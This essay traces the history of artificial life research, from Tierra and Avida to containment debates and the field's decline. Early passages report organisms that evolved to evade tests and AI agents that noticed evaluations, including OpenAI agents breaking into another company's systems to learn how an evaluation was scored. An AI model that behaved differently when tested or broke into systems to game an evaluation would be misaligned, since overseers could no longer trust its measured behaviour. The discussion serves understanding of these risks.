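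The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while people are testing it and pursues its real aims once they can no longer stop it. In *Treacherous turns in the wild*, Muehlhauser (2021) wrote that something like this had already happened twenty years earlier, with Ofria's organisms in Avida. He had heard of the case from Carl Shulman, who saw it in a Chinese social media post and then found it in the collection. The spreadsheet's entry credits Lehman and colleagues as well as Muehlhauser, and follows his wording closely. A linkpost on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, applied the case to trained models that might notice a test, pass it and misbehave after release.

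Muehlhauser used "treacherous turn" for any system that learns to detect a test and hides unwanted behaviour until the test is over. Ofria's organisms fit that definition but not Bostrom's full description, because they had no aims to conceal and did not wait until they were strong enough to resist. The case is good evidence that a system can evade a test without any intelligence, but weak evidence about whether an intelligent system would decide to.

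### AI agents that attend to their tests

Recent AI agents have also paid attention to how people evaluate them. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. They seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on newer Claude models in a replay of a scenario where an earlier model had attacked a real software project. The newer models attacked less and more often said that they were being tested.

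Language models that recognize evaluations resemble Ofria's organisms, but the causes differ. An Avida organism reacted to particular numbers because its ancestors had survived by doing so, and it could not reason about an unfamiliar test. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, including writing about tests, and can reason about an unfamiliar evaluation during it. Its output can also include its suspicions, which gives evaluators a clue that Ofria did not have.

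Ofria's test produced the evasion by deleting the organisms that failed and keeping the ones that hid. Evaluating a finished model once does not have this effect, but repeatedly retraining a model until it passes the same test is much closer to what Ofria did.

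## How artificial life researchers thought about control and danger

Ofria's organisms spoiled an experiment but could not act outside Avida. From the field's first years, some artificial life researchers also thought about organisms that might escape, multiply in the wider world and evolve beyond anyone's control.

### Farmer and Belin's forecast

Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, gave the fullest early warning in *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (Farmer and Belin, 1990). They wrote it for a symposium honouring the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked the speakers where their work would lead in 50 to 100 years. They answered that a new class of organisms would probably emerge in that time. People would design the first ones, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. Farmer and Belin thought the result could be "either the ugliest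 terrestrial disaster, or the most beautiful creation of humanity".

Farmer and Belin guessed that artificial life would fully emerge by the middle of the twenty-first century. They based this date partly on a calculation about hardware. If the brain has 10¹⁰ neurons and each switches at 100 bits per second, its raw capacity is 10¹² bits per second. Computing power had been growing a thousandfold every 20 years, so computers would match that capacity by about 2025. A thousandfold error in the estimate would move the 2025 date by only 20 years. Software was harder to forecast because artificial life would need programs that could learn, write other programs and pursue goals in unfamiliar surroundings. Farmer and Belin guessed that a few conceptual breakthroughs would be enough. They expected economic incentives to bring about artificial life whether or not scientists studied it.

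Farmer and Belin also expected the new organisms to evolve far faster than animals do. The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck had wrongly believed that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring. Human culture does evolve in this way, because people pass on what they have learned. They credited culture with taking humanity to the moon in perhaps 50,000 years, a very short time for biological evolution. An organism that could rewrite its own genome could change its body just as quickly. It could work out what its offspring needed and make the change directly, instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. At first people would do the rewriting, much as engineers revise the plans for a car, and more intelligent organisms would later do it themselves.

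The mathematician I. J. Good had made a similar argument in 1965 about machines that design better machines, but Farmer and Belin did not cite him. Their version requires the organism to predict what a change to its genome will do. They had called the difficulty of such prediction the main obstacle to redesigning natural organisms, because the effect of one gene depends on many others.

Farmer and Belin most feared that an army would build war machines that reproduced themselves. People might later agree to dismantle the machines and find that they could not. A war between such machines would destroy the countries that had built them, and the surviving machines might be more hostile than their makers. Countries had found it hard to agree to give up nuclear weapons once they existed, so Farmer and Belin wanted treaties before anyone built the machines.

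They did not conclude that people should prevent artificial life. They argued that no species lasts forever and that humans might be the first to create their own successors, who could be "glorious, enlightened creatures" wiser than their makers. In their view, rejecting artificial life without deeper thought therefore "reflects a shallow anthropocentrism". They compared humanity to the parents in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, who are proud of what their children will become and sad that they cannot take part.

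This argument is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that only human beings matter. But the fact that every species eventually disappears is no reason to welcome or hasten a particular replacement. Farmer and Belin accepted that the successors could also be "cold and malevolent", so the case for creating them depends on being able to influence how they turn out.

### A computer inside a computer

Farmer and Belin wrote that all "responsible researchers" in the field already practised containment. They gave the example of Rasmussen's version of Core War, whose programs ran only inside a specialised simulation and so could not get into the computer's operating system.

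A few months earlier, Ray had a riskier plan to evolve programs in the memory of a real personal computer, which Steven Levy describes in his book *Artificial Life* (1992). Ray would keep the machine off the network, label it "containment facility" and put metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. Levy pointed out that carelessness or sabotage could still have let the programs out, and that selection would then have favoured whichever were hardest to eradicate. In November 1988, about a year before Ray took his idea to Los Alamos, a Cornell student had released the Internet Worm, which clogged thousands of machines even though it could not evolve.

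Langton and Farmer suggested that Ray simulate an imaginary computer inside the real one. No physical machine runs Tierra's language, so a Tierran program copied to another computer does nothing. Besides being safer, this design improved the experiment because it let Ray create a language that tolerated mutations.

This kind of containment does not depend on how the organisms behave. They can be as aggressive as selection makes them, as long as their code cannot act on anything outside. This works well for organisms that people only want to watch.

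### Evolving programs across a network

At the fourth artificial life conference, in 1994, Ray proposed protecting rain forest in Costa Rica and creating a reserve for digital organisms on the internet. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) hoped to set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. He thought evolution in Tierra had stayed simple because nothing could beat a program of 20 to 60 bytes that copied itself quickly. On a network, Tierra would run only when a computer's owner was not using it, so the available processor time would vary by place and hour. Programs might evolve to sense where processor time was plentiful, and perhaps to migrate around the planet each day to stay where it was night.

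Ray described several safeguards in the proposal and in his *Network Tierra FAQ*:

- The organisms could run only on Tierra's virtual machines and had no access to a computer's disk or its other memory.
- The Tierra program, which carried messages between machines, did not copy itself or evolve.
- If an organism asked to move to some network address, the program substituted the closest address of a participating machine.
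- Ray would limit how much data each organism could send. If traffic was still too heavy, he would charge the organisms for it, so that they evolved to send less.
- Sun Microsystems had hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert known for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the project.

In *Containment*, the safety section of the proposal, Ray compared Tierra to email. He wrote that people are beyond control and sometimes malicious, but that their messages do not harm the network "because they are just data". This was too reassuring, because some programs treat parts of a data file as commands, and a virus can spread in this way, as Spafford (1994) noted in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*. By the end of the 1990s, viruses were spreading through email on a large scale. Tierran code was safer than email because nothing outside Tierra would run it, but that protection depended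 on the Tierra program having no serious bugs.

Shimomura raised this problem in general terms at a 1995 workshop. According to *Security* (Ray, 1995), an account of the discussion, he distinguished what designers want a system to do, what they think it does and what it really does, and said that the last can be very hard to prove. The participants still agreed unanimously that escape was not a realistic danger. They were probably right, because an organism would have needed a working program in the host computer's own language to escape from Tierra, and selection would not have favoured the early steps towards one. Evolution had already exploited bugs in other simulators, but in those cases a small change brought an immediate advantage.

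The workshop participants spent more time on how people might misuse the network. A network of Tierra machines might become one of the largest computers in the world, and a hacker could design an organism that spread through it while doing the hacker's own calculations, such as breaking codes. Ray replied that domesticated organisms do not survive in the wild. He argued that the extra work would slow the hacker's organisms down, so selection would remove either the organisms or the calculation. Shimomura was not convinced, but everyone agreed that a hacker could succeed by setting up fake machines and flooding the network with new copies. They also worried about privacy, because the speed of Tierra on a machine showed when its owner was using it.

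Ray had set up a trial network for Shimomura to test, but *A network experiment* explains that Shimomura did not want to test it during the workshop. A second workshop, in 1996, included a session on another participant's efforts to subvert Tierra, according to the contents page of Ray's *Second Tierra Workshop Report*.

Ray ran three evolutionary tests between November 1996 and January 1997, each lasting a few days, on about 140 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe. He started with a program that compared machines by how much processor time they offered per organism and sent its offspring to the best one it had found. Simpler programs that chose a machine at random outcompeted it. Ray suspected that organisms did not live long enough to compare many machines. In preliminary runs, more than 90% of migrating organisms had been lost in transit, and selection soon favoured those that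 did not migrate.

One problem did concern control. The organisms could query other machines about their conditions, but mutations damaged the code that decided when this information was out of date, and the organisms began to send far too many queries. Ray fixed this by having the Tierra program collect the information for them. The organisms never became more complex, so the reserve did not produce its Cambrian explosion.

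Ray said the most common fear about the project was that his organisms would run wild on the internet. He probably encouraged this fear by describing "wild" organisms living in a "digital jungle". The literary scholar Katherine Hayles examined this language in *Narratives of Artificial Life*, pointing out that Tierra's visible output was a set of bar charts and that the people interpreting the code supplied the drama of struggle and survival.

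### The dispute over computer viruses

Farmer and Belin used computer viruses, which were already spreading, as their first example of something close to artificial life. They listed eight properties of living things and argued that computer viruses had most of them. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, added growth to the list, applied it to the same viruses, and concluded that they were not alive.

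| Property | Farmer and Belin | Spafford |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | A virus copies itself to other computers | The computer does the copying, as a factory builds from a blueprint |
| Metabolism | A virus uses the computer's electrical energy | The computer would use the same energy without the virus |
| Interdependent parts | Erasing a few instructions can kill a virus | A virus works again once someone puts it back together, unlike a dead animal |
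| Evolution | Viruses evolve, but mainly through human programmers | Changes made by programmers are not evolution |

The two sides largely agreed on how viruses behaved. Spafford's points about copying and energy would also exclude Tierra's organisms, because a computer has to run them. His point about evolution would not exclude them, and it matters most for safety. Programmers had to write each new kind of virus, while Tierra's parasites evolved ways around their hosts' defences without a programmer's help. Spafford doubted that a virus could ever evolve this way, because he expected any virus capable of it to be too large to spread.

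Computer viruses were dangerous even without evolving. Reports suggested that the number of infected systems was doubling every year, and bugs caused even viruses meant to be harmless to do damage. Spafford compared experiments with viruses to experiments with smallpox or anthrax. "Self-reproducing code is easier to write than to control," he wrote. He recommended that researchers study viruses on specially built systems, so different from ordinary computers that the viruses could not work anywhere else. Tierra is based on the same principle.

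He also feared that calling viruses alive would attract careless people to write more of them. Mark Ludwig, who wrote *The Little Black Book of Computer Viruses*, took nearly the opposite view. In a 1995 *Wired* article, excerpted by Elon University, the journalist Julian Dibbell reported that Ludwig thought viruses behaved like living things and wondered whether people could understand life better by creating something similar. Tierra weakens Ludwig's case for working with viruses, since Ray had already studied parasites and hosts in code that could not infect anyone's computer.

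### Kelly's case for giving up control

Kevin Kelly, who had reported on the second artificial life workshop, treated the loss of control as a design principle. In his 1994 book *Out of Control*, he contrasted machines built like clocks with systems that work like swarms. The parts of a clock act in a fixed order, so its maker can understand and predict it. A beehive has thousands of members acting at once with nobody in charge. Kelly argued that swarms are better at adapting, evolving, surviving damage and producing novelty, but that they are also wasteful, slow to get going, and hard to predict, understand or control.

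Kelly thought the benefits were inseparable from these drawbacks. An engineer who specifies everything a system will do leaves it no room to find something better. Kelly's examples included Danny Hillis's sorting programs, which had evolved against ever harder tests. Hillis told him he would rather fly in an aeroplane run by software evolved this way than in one run by software he had written himself.

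Kelly still preferred clockwork systems for jobs that demand tight control. He thought that people could steer a swarm as a shepherd steers a flock, by applying pressure at the right points.

He was right that nobody can both dictate a result and be surprised by it, but a designer can give up control over what evolves and still limit what it may do. Ray did not choose the forms his programs took, but he decided what they could reach and could switch them off. Ofria eventually capped copying rates and left evolution otherwise free. The comparison with a shepherd also assumes knowledge of how the organism behaves. Shepherds can use a dog because they know sheep are afraid of it, whereas somebody dealing with an unfamiliar evolved organism would first have to find out what it avoids and what it seeks.

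### Ethical principles and the question of goals

In 2000 a group that included Ray, Rasmussen and Adami put ethics last on a list of 14 challenges for the field. Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues, in *Open Problems in Artificial Life*, called for ethical principles in four areas:

- For the biosphere, they warned that engineered organisms could change it quickly and irreversibly. They applied the same concern to the internet, where viruses would be much worse if they evolved by themselves.
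- For human life, they were concerned about growing dependence on artificial life and its effect on beliefs about life, death and the mind.
- For the new organisms, they noted that researchers had rules for experiments on people and animals but none for artificial creatures, which might one day need them.
- For the uses of the research, they mentioned military and commercial applications, and conflicts of interest between researchers and the bodies that fund them.

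They proposed no principles themselves. Elsewhere in the list, they wrote that many people thought it "only a matter of time" before artificial life produced intelligent machines that set their own goals. They posed the challenge of predicting and explaining the part such machines would play in evolution, but did not ask how anyone might influence the machines' goals.

Other writers in the field also gave this subject little attention. Farmer and Belin said that people would shape the "innate drives" of artificial organisms, at least at first, but did not explain how. They hoped that great intelligence might lead to enlightened behaviour, but gave no reason to expect it.

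Ray came closer to the practical problem, because he planned to turn organisms from the reserve into products. Breeders would make them more useful and less unruly, then "neuter" them so that they could not reproduce, and users would run them without mutation. When people asked how anyone could check evolved code, Ray answered that nobody can inspect a puppy's brain or genes, but its owner can see whether it barks at strangers and is friendly to the family. In his view, the code did not need checking if it performed well. However, Ofria's organisms later performed as required in every test and differently everywhere else. Neutering would stop an organism from spreading or evolving further, but it would not correct a goal that was wrong from the start.

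The neglect is understandable, because Tierra's organisms were mostly fewer than 100 instructions long and had nothing resembling a goal. Ackley and Littman's agents did have a rudimentary goal, encoded in a small network whose weights a researcher could read and edit, but Bedau and colleagues did not mention these agents. In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, made the goals of evolved minds central to his case against evolved AI.

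In his commercial plans, Ray expected the first useful organisms to be autonomous agents that worked on the network for their owners. He suggested translating their code to run directly on ordinary computers, which would have made them faster but also taken them out of the virtual machine that had kept them harmless.

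## Why the field lost its prominence

Steven Levy's 1992 book presented artificial life as a rich new area of science. Ten years later, *The death of artificial life*, a blog post by an admirer of the book, described the field as marginal again. Researchers were still working and still had a journal and a conference, but they had lost Langton, their base at a famous institute, and most of the public's attention.

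### What faded and what continued

Conference attendance did not collapse. In *Collective Intelligence of the Artificial Life Community on Its Own Successes, Failures*, Rasmussen, Raven and colleagues (2003) report that about 240 people attended the seventh conference, in Portland, Oregon, in 2000, more than had attended the first workshop. They thought that as many as a thousand other people in the field did not attend. *The past, present, and future of artificial life* notes that use of the phrase "artificial life" in books levelled off after peaking in 1997.

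The field had been small even when it was famous. In *From Complexity to Perplexity*, a sceptical article for *Scientific American*, Horgan (1995) reported that the Santa Fe Institute supported only six full-time researchers across all its subjects. Its budget that year was $5 million, about half of it from the federal government. An institute of that size could lose a subject when one or two people left. Langton left in the late 1990s and has published no research since. Ray turned from Tierra to databases of real genomes.

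Some people at the institute still pursue Langton's question, but in a different way. Chris Kempes, a mathematical biologist there, looks for laws that hold for any possible life by studying statistics on existing organisms, according to Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create 'Artificial Life' Evolve, Too?* (about 2023). It is unclear whether the institute lost interest in building artificial life before Langton left or because he left.

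After the Portland conference, researchers founded the International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL), which took over the journal and the conferences. The journal reached its 30th volume in 2024, which its editors marked with an essay, Dorin and Stepney's *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?* (2024). The 27th conference took place in Waterloo, Ontario, in August 2026, and Nehaniv, Lewis and colleagues (2026) edited its proceedings. ISAL lists Prague as the location of the next conference.

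The field's old subjects are still on the programme. One of the two best-paper awards at ALIFE 2026 went to a study of how mutually beneficial symbiosis can limit hosts' diversity and complexity. A workshop, *Artificial Life in the Wild*, invited work on agents driven by language models, as well as failures and negative results. The conference's academic standing is modest. The listing for Adams, Blanco and colleagues' *Transformational Novelty with an Automata Meta-Chemistry* (2026), a paper presented there, gives the conference's rank as C in ICORE, which rates computer science conferences up to A*.

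The effect of funding is harder to trace. Rasmussen and colleagues wrote that artificial life researchers struggled to win grants because their work crossed disciplines and had only loose ties to any of them, but they gave no figures.

### Claims that ran ahead of the results

In the first issue of the journal, Langton wrote that artificial life would reach beyond biology "into a realm we do not yet have a name for". Farmer and Belin called the arrival of artificial life the most significant event since the emergence of human beings. An article in Times Higher Education used their forecast as its example of the "hubristic claims" of strong artificial life. Farmer and Belin allowed until the middle of this century or later, so their forecast has not failed, but it could do little for the field's reputation in the meantime.

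One bold claim could be tested immediately. Langton and the physicist Norman Packard had experimented with cellular automata, the grids of simple cells that von Neumann used. They concluded that a grid's ability to store and process information peaks in a narrow band between rules that produce repetition and rules that produce disorder. Packard named this band the "edge of chaos", and popular books presented it as the place where life and other complex things arise. James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell, also at the Santa Fe Institute, then ran their own studies of cellular automata, but their results did not support the conclusion. Mitchell complained to Horgan that defenders of the idea kept changing its definition.

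Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who helped found the institute, described a more general fault he called the reminiscence syndrome. A researcher notices that a simulation looks like something in nature and immediately treats it as a model of that thing, although the likeness may be accidental. The economist Brian Arthur, another member, blamed journalists for 90% of the exaggeration. But journalists can't be the whole explanation, because Langton, Farmer and Belin wrote their boldest claims themselves.

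Horgan was writing about the whole study of complex systems, including artificial life, and he chose his sources to support his argument. But people in the field shared some of his worries. Rasmussen and colleagues asked the Portland participants what a professional society should do for them, and reducing hype ranked first among 13 possible tasks.

### "Fact-free science"

The best-known criticism came from John Maynard Smith, a pioneer of mathematical biology who had twice spent a week at the institute. He told Horgan that artificial life was "basically a fact-free science". He said that on his last visit he was the only person to mention a fact, and that the others thought it was in bad taste.

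Maynard Smith had made the same point in a public debate with Stuart Kauffman, his former student, who used simulations to study the origin of life. Maynard Smith said that he could spend a whole week in Santa Fe without hearing a single fact. Kauffman replied, "Now that's a fact!", and everyone laughed, according to the institute bulletin's account, which the engineer Brian Harper reproduced in a 1996 mailing-list post. The bulletin said that the two liked each other and admired each other's work. Harper argued that Maynard Smith would not have kept going back if he had thought the field worthless.

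Kauffman partly agreed with the criticism. He told Horgan that at some point he could no longer distinguish talk about the world from "really neat computer games and art forms and toys". He said that he almost always ran his own simulations to find out how something in the world works.

Biologists were troubled by how little they could learn about real organisms from programs such as Tierra. Nothing in Tierra came from measurements of real parasites, so it could do little to explain why a particular parasite had lost some of its genes. It could show that simple rules are enough to produce parasitism, but not that parasitism in nature arose in the same way.

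Horgan went further and argued that no simulation of a natural system could meet this standard. He relied on a 1994 paper in *Science* by the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, who held that nobody can prove that a numerical model of an open system is true, because knowledge of such a system is always partial. The argument applies equally to climate and groundwater models, which scientists use successfully. Even if nobody can prove a model true, it can still make predictions that could turn out false, and Maynard Smith complained that artificial life researchers seldom made such predictions.

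Some artificial life researchers later connected their work more closely to biology. Bedau, Snyder and Packard compared their artificial worlds with the fossil record in 1998. In 2003, Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study a question biologists had been asking since Darwin. According to the 2014 review, biologists now commonly use computational models that would have counted as artificial life in the 1990s. Maynard Smith's remark therefore fairly described much of the early work, but the fault lay in how people used the method. By the time the better studies appeared, the field had lost much of its audience.

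### Why the programs seemed to need no data

The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich spent several months at the Santa Fe Institute and interviewed Langton, Ray, Holland and others. Hayles, who summarises his findings, reports that many of them used the word "world" for any closed and consistent system in which simple laws support more complicated events. Several thought the real world was fundamentally mathematical, and others thought it consisted of information. For someone who believes this, a program with simple laws is a small world of the same kind as the real one, and its inhabitants are worth studying for their own sake.

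Hayles adds a political reason for the claim that programs are alive. A new field has to justify itself to older ones. If Tierra is only a simulation, any result may be an artefact of the software, and the researcher has to show that the same mechanism operates in nature. The researcher doesn't have to show this if Tierra's organisms are alive, because they are then a second example of life. Langton compared such organisms to synthetic chemicals. Chemists had learned a great deal once they could make compounds not found in nature, and he expected biologists to benefit in the same way.

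Hayles describes three levels of story in the field. The first is about the programs, with their ancestors, parasites and struggles for survival. In the second, researchers explain what their field can offer biology. The third is about the future of humans alongside their silicon relatives. Each story makes the next more plausible, since a reader who thinks of a string of code as a parasite will more readily accept it as a new form of life. The institute's promotional video showed Tierra's programs as solid, ant-like creatures moving over a landscape. Hayles accepts that Ray and his colleagues would have dismissed the video as an artist's picture with no scientific standing.

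Her analysis helps explain how able scientists could go a week without mentioning a fact, but it is weaker as an account of the whole field. Helmreich studied one institute, and other researchers rejected the view he found there. Rodney Brooks built robots because he thought simulated worlds were too simple, and held that "the world is its own best model". Even in Santa Fe, one researcher said of the claim that programs were alive, "It's not the system, it's the observer." Identifying a motive for a claim also does not show whether the claim is true. Langton's comparison with chemistry fails because each digital world follows laws its programmer chose. Synthetic compounds obey the same physical laws as natural ones, so chemists can test general theories on both.

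### No agreed measure of success

The Portland survey asked people in the field to name its most significant failures. They answered in their own words, and Rasmussen and colleagues sorted the answers into categories:

| Failure | Responses |
|---|---:|
| Too little theoretical or experimental grounding | 45 |
| No agreement on which problems to work on | 39 |
| Too little connection to other sciences | 31 |
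| Too little relation to reality | 23 |
| Too much hype | 17 |
| No outstanding application | 10 |
| Too little good publicity | 7 |

Only 71 people replied to the survey, about half of them students or postdoctoral researchers. The form offered sample answers, which respondents tended to repeat, so the exact ranking of the answers means little. The 16 biologists most often named the lack of rigour, and the 35 computer scientists most often named the lack of direction.

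Researchers also lacked agreed definitions. The physicist Seth Lloyd had listed at least 31 definitions of complexity by the early 1990s, and nobody had settled what life was. This cannot by itself explain why the field faded, because researchers had also lacked agreed definitions while it was growing. AI researchers did not agree on what intelligence was either, but they could measure progress on tasks such as chess. According to *The relationship between matter and life* (Brooks, 2001), a chess program of 1965 considered a few thousand moves per second, while Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, considered 200 million using essentially the same ideas.

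Artificial life had no benchmark like chess, where researchers could measure progress by counting wins. Such a benchmark was hard to devise because the field's central aim was evolution without an end point, which proved far harder to measure. When Scientific American revisited the field in about 2023, it still found no shared standards for judging the work.

### The open problems of 2000, a quarter of a century later

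The organisers of the Portland conference tried to give the field the direction it lacked. Bedau and colleagues modelled their list of 14 open problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list for mathematicians. They hoped for significant progress on the first ten within a decade, but admitted that they often could not state a problem precisely enough to measure progress on it.

The first problem Bedau and colleagues set was to make a simple organism in the laboratory from non-living chemicals, one that would feed, reproduce, evolve and die. In the 2010s the geneticist Craig Venter and his team put synthetic genomes into bacterial cells whose own genomes they had removed, and the cells reproduced. This was a great achievement, but it relied on existing cells. Bedau and colleagues had already said that stripping down existing cells might help lead to a solution but would not be one. In 2021 another team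 made "xenobots", clumps of frog cells that swim and gather loose cells into new clumps. The philosopher Carol Cleland compares such work to rebuilding a car with some plastic parts and calling it an alternative car.

The second problem was to show the same transition from non-life to life inside a computer. Bedau and colleagues wrote that self-copying programs arising from random instructions would not count unless the organisms' internal organisation and boundaries also arose from the activity of simpler parts. The replicators that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues obtained from random bytes in 2024 are very close to what this condition excludes, because the computer itself divided the memory into programs of 64 bytes. In *Towards Origins of Virtual Artificial Life*, Stepney (2025) found significant progress on single mechanisms and some systems that were arguably "partially alive", but no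 virtual system that met all the requirements for life.

The fourth problem was to simulate a single-celled organism through its whole life, with its behaviour arising from its molecules. Bedau and colleagues estimated that simulating every molecule would take at least 1,000 times the volume and 10¹² times the duration of the largest simulations of 2000. Together that is a factor of 10¹⁵, or about 50 doublings of computing power, which would take 75 years at one doubling every 18 months. The 26 years to 2026 would have supplied about 17 doublings, so nobody should have expected a complete solution yet. Biologists have taken shortcuts instead. In 2012 a group at Stanford University simulated one cycle of growth and division in the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* by combining separate models of its main processes. The problem also requires the simulated cell to evolve, which theirs did not.

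Open-ended evolution, the question most of the Portland respondents wanted the field to address, remains unsolved. In 2026, Adams and colleagues still described it as a goal and reported initial studies of a system in which programs can modify both their own code and the language they are written in. This work is also relevant to the fifth problem, which is how new rules can arise in a living system without anyone specifying them in advance.

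The eleventh problem on Bedau and colleagues' list was to show intelligence emerging in an artificial living system, and they asked whether intelligence is best studied only in living things. Engineers have since made highly intelligent machines by training language models on human writing, and these models do not need to feed, grow or reproduce. For anyone who wants to build intelligence, the answer to their question turned out to be no, which removed one of the main reasons for an AI researcher to study artificial life first.

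The list gave researchers common questions, and many papers at the next conference referred to it. But the most striking results on the first and fourth problems came from geneticists and cell biologists, who worked with real organisms and had far more money.

### Brooks's missing ingredient

In his 2001 article in *Nature*, Brooks asked why models of living things never worked as well as the things themselves. Engineers could predict the behaviour of fluids, planets and nuclear explosions. Critics had called both AI and artificial life failures, although products of both were in everyday use, because neither had made anything that a person could mistake for a living organism for more than an instant. Brooks considered four explanations:

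1. The models have a few wrong settings.
2. They are too simple, and would work if researchers combined enough of the parts they already have.
3. The computers are too slow.
4. The models lack something fundamental that nobody has yet imagined.

He doubted that the models just had the wrong settings, because somebody would probably have stumbled on the right ones by then. He also thought it unlikely that models of so many different aspects of biology were all too simple. He took more seriously the possibility that they lacked computing power. Garry Kasparov had felt that Deep Blue played as though it had a plan, when it was only searching faster than earlier machines.

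Brooks was most interested in the fourth explanation, that models of life might be missing an ingredient. Similarly, if programmers who do not quite understand physics simulate elastic balls without mass, the balls fall correctly at first, and the mistake shows only when they collide. The missing ingredient could be an unknown property of matter, which Brooks called "new stuff", or it could be "new mathematics". To explain the second possibility, he imagined scientists who find a working computer but have no concept of computation. They could measure its electrical signals for years without understanding it, yet the concept they needed would not contradict any physics they knew. Researchers had already tried chaos theory and several other techniques as the missing mathematics, with disappointing results.

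In *Beyond Computation* (2002), Brooks said that he had moved his research away from humanoid robots the year before to study what distinguishes living from non-living matter.

Later progress in AI counted against Brooks's suggestion that computers might need some new principle before they could separate objects from their background, read facial expressions or recognise objects in general. Neural networks now do all of these. Their designers improved the training methods, but most of the gain came from more layers, more data and much faster computers. Brooks had given a change from three layers to five as an example of a minor adjustment that was unlikely to be the answer.

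Researchers still don't know whether artificial life simulations are missing some ingredient. Simulated worlds such as Channon's Geb are tiny compared with a biosphere, so their failure to behave like one is weak evidence that an ingredient is missing.

Kauffman is now more pessimistic than Brooks was. He told Scientific American that open-ended evolution is out of the field's reach because organisms keep evolving new uses for old parts, as birds did with feathers, and nobody can list the possible uses in advance. This is a good argument against predicting what evolution will produce, but it does not follow that nobody can build a system that evolves in this way, since Ray built one that produced parasites he had not predicted.

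### The parts that left

Several subjects from the early artificial life workshops succeeded outside the field. Genetic algorithm researchers have their own large conference. Film studios animate crowds with methods descended from Reynolds's boids, and engineers have used artificial evolution to design turbines. The Mars rover Sojourner, which drove itself for part of its mission in 1997, used Brooks's approach to robotics. Rasmussen and colleagues counted evolutionary computing and genetic programming among the field's successes, and pointed out that funding agencies recognise narrower communities more easily.

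Some of these subjects existed before the field did, so it is not quite right to say they left it. Holland published his book on genetic algorithms in 1975, twelve years before the first workshop. Dorin and Stepney describe that workshop as gathering work that people had mostly done between the 1950s and the 1980s. Langton had brought existing lines of research together under one name, and some of the researchers later found that they did not need it. The remaining question, what all possible life has in common, belonged to no other discipline and was the hardest to answer.

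Practitioners have used this history to argue that the field matured rather than failed. Lana Sinapayen, an artificial life researcher at Sony, wrote in The Gradient in 2019 that it had stayed "small but stable" and that AI researchers had forgotten how much they owed to it. Langton came to think that artificial life should eventually mean the same thing as biology. By that standard, it is a sign of success when biologists run simulations without calling them artificial life.

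The reply is convincing about the methods but less so about the aim. Biologists adopted the simulations to study life on Earth, and most of them are not looking for general laws of life. Practitioners also defend the field in ways that conflict with the claim that it has matured. The astrobiologist Sara Walker calls it "preparadigmatic", meaning too young to have settled its basic ideas and methods. That is a reasonable description of a field without agreed standards, but 36 years is a long time to remain at that stage. Takashi Ikegami, of the University of Tokyo, rejects the demand for results and says that one might as well ask about the merit of one's grandmother. This is a fair defence of curiosity, but it gives a funding agency no reason to choose one curious researcher over another.

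### What the dates can settle

Machine learning, which many people would say drew away students and money, grew too late to have caused the original decline. Public interest peaked in 1997 and Langton left at about the same time, while the great expansion of neural networks began around 2012. In 2001 Brooks could still describe AI, like artificial life, as disappointing. Machine learning may well explain why artificial life did not become prominent again, and some artificial life researchers did move into machine learning. But neither the Portland survey nor Sinapayen's essay includes counts of students or grants, so the size of the effect is unknown. Sinapayen expected AI funding to dry up and AI researchers to turn to artificial life for new ideas, but the funding grew enormously.

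The explanations that centre on the 1990s cannot be separated by date, because exaggerated claims, little contact with data and the lack of agreed problems were all present at once, and each made the others worse. Survey respondents saw them as connected. Of the three failures they named most often, each pair appeared together in at least 15 people's answers. Researchers without an agreed test could not show which claims were sound, and biologists who heard the unsound ones had little reason to help devise a test. It is just as hard to tell whether Langton's departure contributed to the decline. The field may already have been fading when he left, or it may have faded partly because he had done so much of the work of holding it together.

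## From open-ended evolution to open-ended learning

The idea of open-ended evolution entered machine learning through researchers who wanted to train robots. Machine learning researchers usually reward a program for getting closer to a goal, and the program often gets stuck partway. Artificial life researchers had built worlds with no goal except survival, and those worlds ran out of novelty. Lehman and Stanley (2008) proposed one remedy for both problems in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, a paper presented at that year's artificial life conference. They suggested selecting candidates simply for doing something new.

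They named Tierra, PolyWorld and Geb as earlier attempts at open-ended evolution, and adopted Standish's view that an open-ended system is one that keeps producing novel forms. They acknowledged that most of the field also required a continuing supply of useful adaptations. Dropping that requirement let them apply the idea outside artificial worlds, because a researcher can look for novelty in almost any task.

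### How novelty search works

A goal-based score fails when the route to the goal first leads away from it, and researchers call such a score deceptive. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when a person tries to pull their fingers out. The person has to push their fingers together first, which a score for pulling them apart would never reward.

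Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards difference from what came before. For a robot in a maze, it works as follows:

1. The computer runs the robot for a fixed time and records its behaviour, which here means only the place where it ends up.
2. It compares that place with the end points of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared.
3. It finds the k closest end points and averages their distances. This average is the robot's novelty.
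4. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, the robot's end point goes into the archive.
5. The most novel robots reproduce with mutations, and the cycle repeats.

In symbols, the novelty of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours in behaviour. Suppose k is 3. A robot that stops in a crowded corner, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its neighbours, has a novelty of 2. One that reaches an empty corridor, at distances of 20, 25 and 30, has a novelty of 25 and is much more likely to reproduce, even if the corridor leads away from the exit.

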